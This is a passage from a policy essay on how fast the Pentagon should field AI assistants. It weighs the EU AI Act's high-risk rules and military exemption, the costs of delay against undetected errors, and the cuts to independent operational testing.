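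The brigade's supply assistant would therefore be exempt in Europe, while the benefits office's assistant might count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. High-risk systems have to meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and the people overseeing them have to be made aware of automation bias. In some cases, these requirements do not apply to an assistant that only prepares material for an official's assessment. As with America's "principal basis", whether a system counts as high-risk may depend on how much the official decides.

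The military exemption is easier to defend for secret weapons than for office software. An army's personnel department could use the same language model as a civil ministry, for nearly the same work, without any of the Act's protections. A defence ministry could voluntarily adopt the civil standards for such uses, which would let it reuse tests that civil agencies have already paid for. The American law on assessing models partly provides for such reuse by requiring a procedure for accepting other agencies' assessments.

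### The dispute over speed

There are good reasons to field assistants quickly. Language models improve so fast that a model approved after a year of testing may be worse than its untested successor. Delay also causes losses that won't appear in any accident report. If GenAI.mil saved each of 2 million users ten minutes a week, it would save about 333,000 hours a week in total, and withholding it for a month would waste about 1.4 million hours of work. Staff who have no approved assistant may also paste documents into an unapproved one at home.

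Hegseth also argues that giving software to operators provides feedback within days. He is right that real use reveals problems that no tester thought of. He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treats barriers in testing and authorisation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A slow approval can be an operational risk if an enemy already has something better.

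But users can report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose the 2 million users ask five questions each a week, 1% of the answers are wrong, and users catch half of those. They will then unknowingly act on 50,000 wrong answers a week, none of which will appear in the feedback. If these mistakes take more than about seven hours each to put right, on average, the assistant wastes more time than it saves. A badly worded memo probably takes a few minutes to fix. A misread contract could take weeks, and nobody can measure the harm from a targeting error in hours.

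These figures are all invented, and the department needs real ones, but they suggest that a single deadline for all assistants makes little sense. An assistant that drafts travel forms could reasonably go to some users straight away while experts check a random sample of its answers. Agent Network should have to pass a test with planted errors before any commander relies on it in an operation, even if that takes longer than 30 days.

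Former defence officials made a similar distinction about the cuts to the operational test office. *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports their view that the cuts could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight. But independent testers can be slow or insist on a method that suits tanks better than software, which weakens the critics' case. Some of the delay is avoidable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommends that programme managers agree measures with testers and operators early and keep revising them as the system develops. CNAS (2025) also suggests adapting test safety rules to AI so that testers can work more efficiently.

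Reforms like these would make testing faster without weakening it, but they need more people and better equipment. The operational test office called for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, including for AI (DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*). The Pentagon will need to test models every month if it wants to replace them that often, but it has cut three quarters of the civilian posts at the office best placed to check that work.
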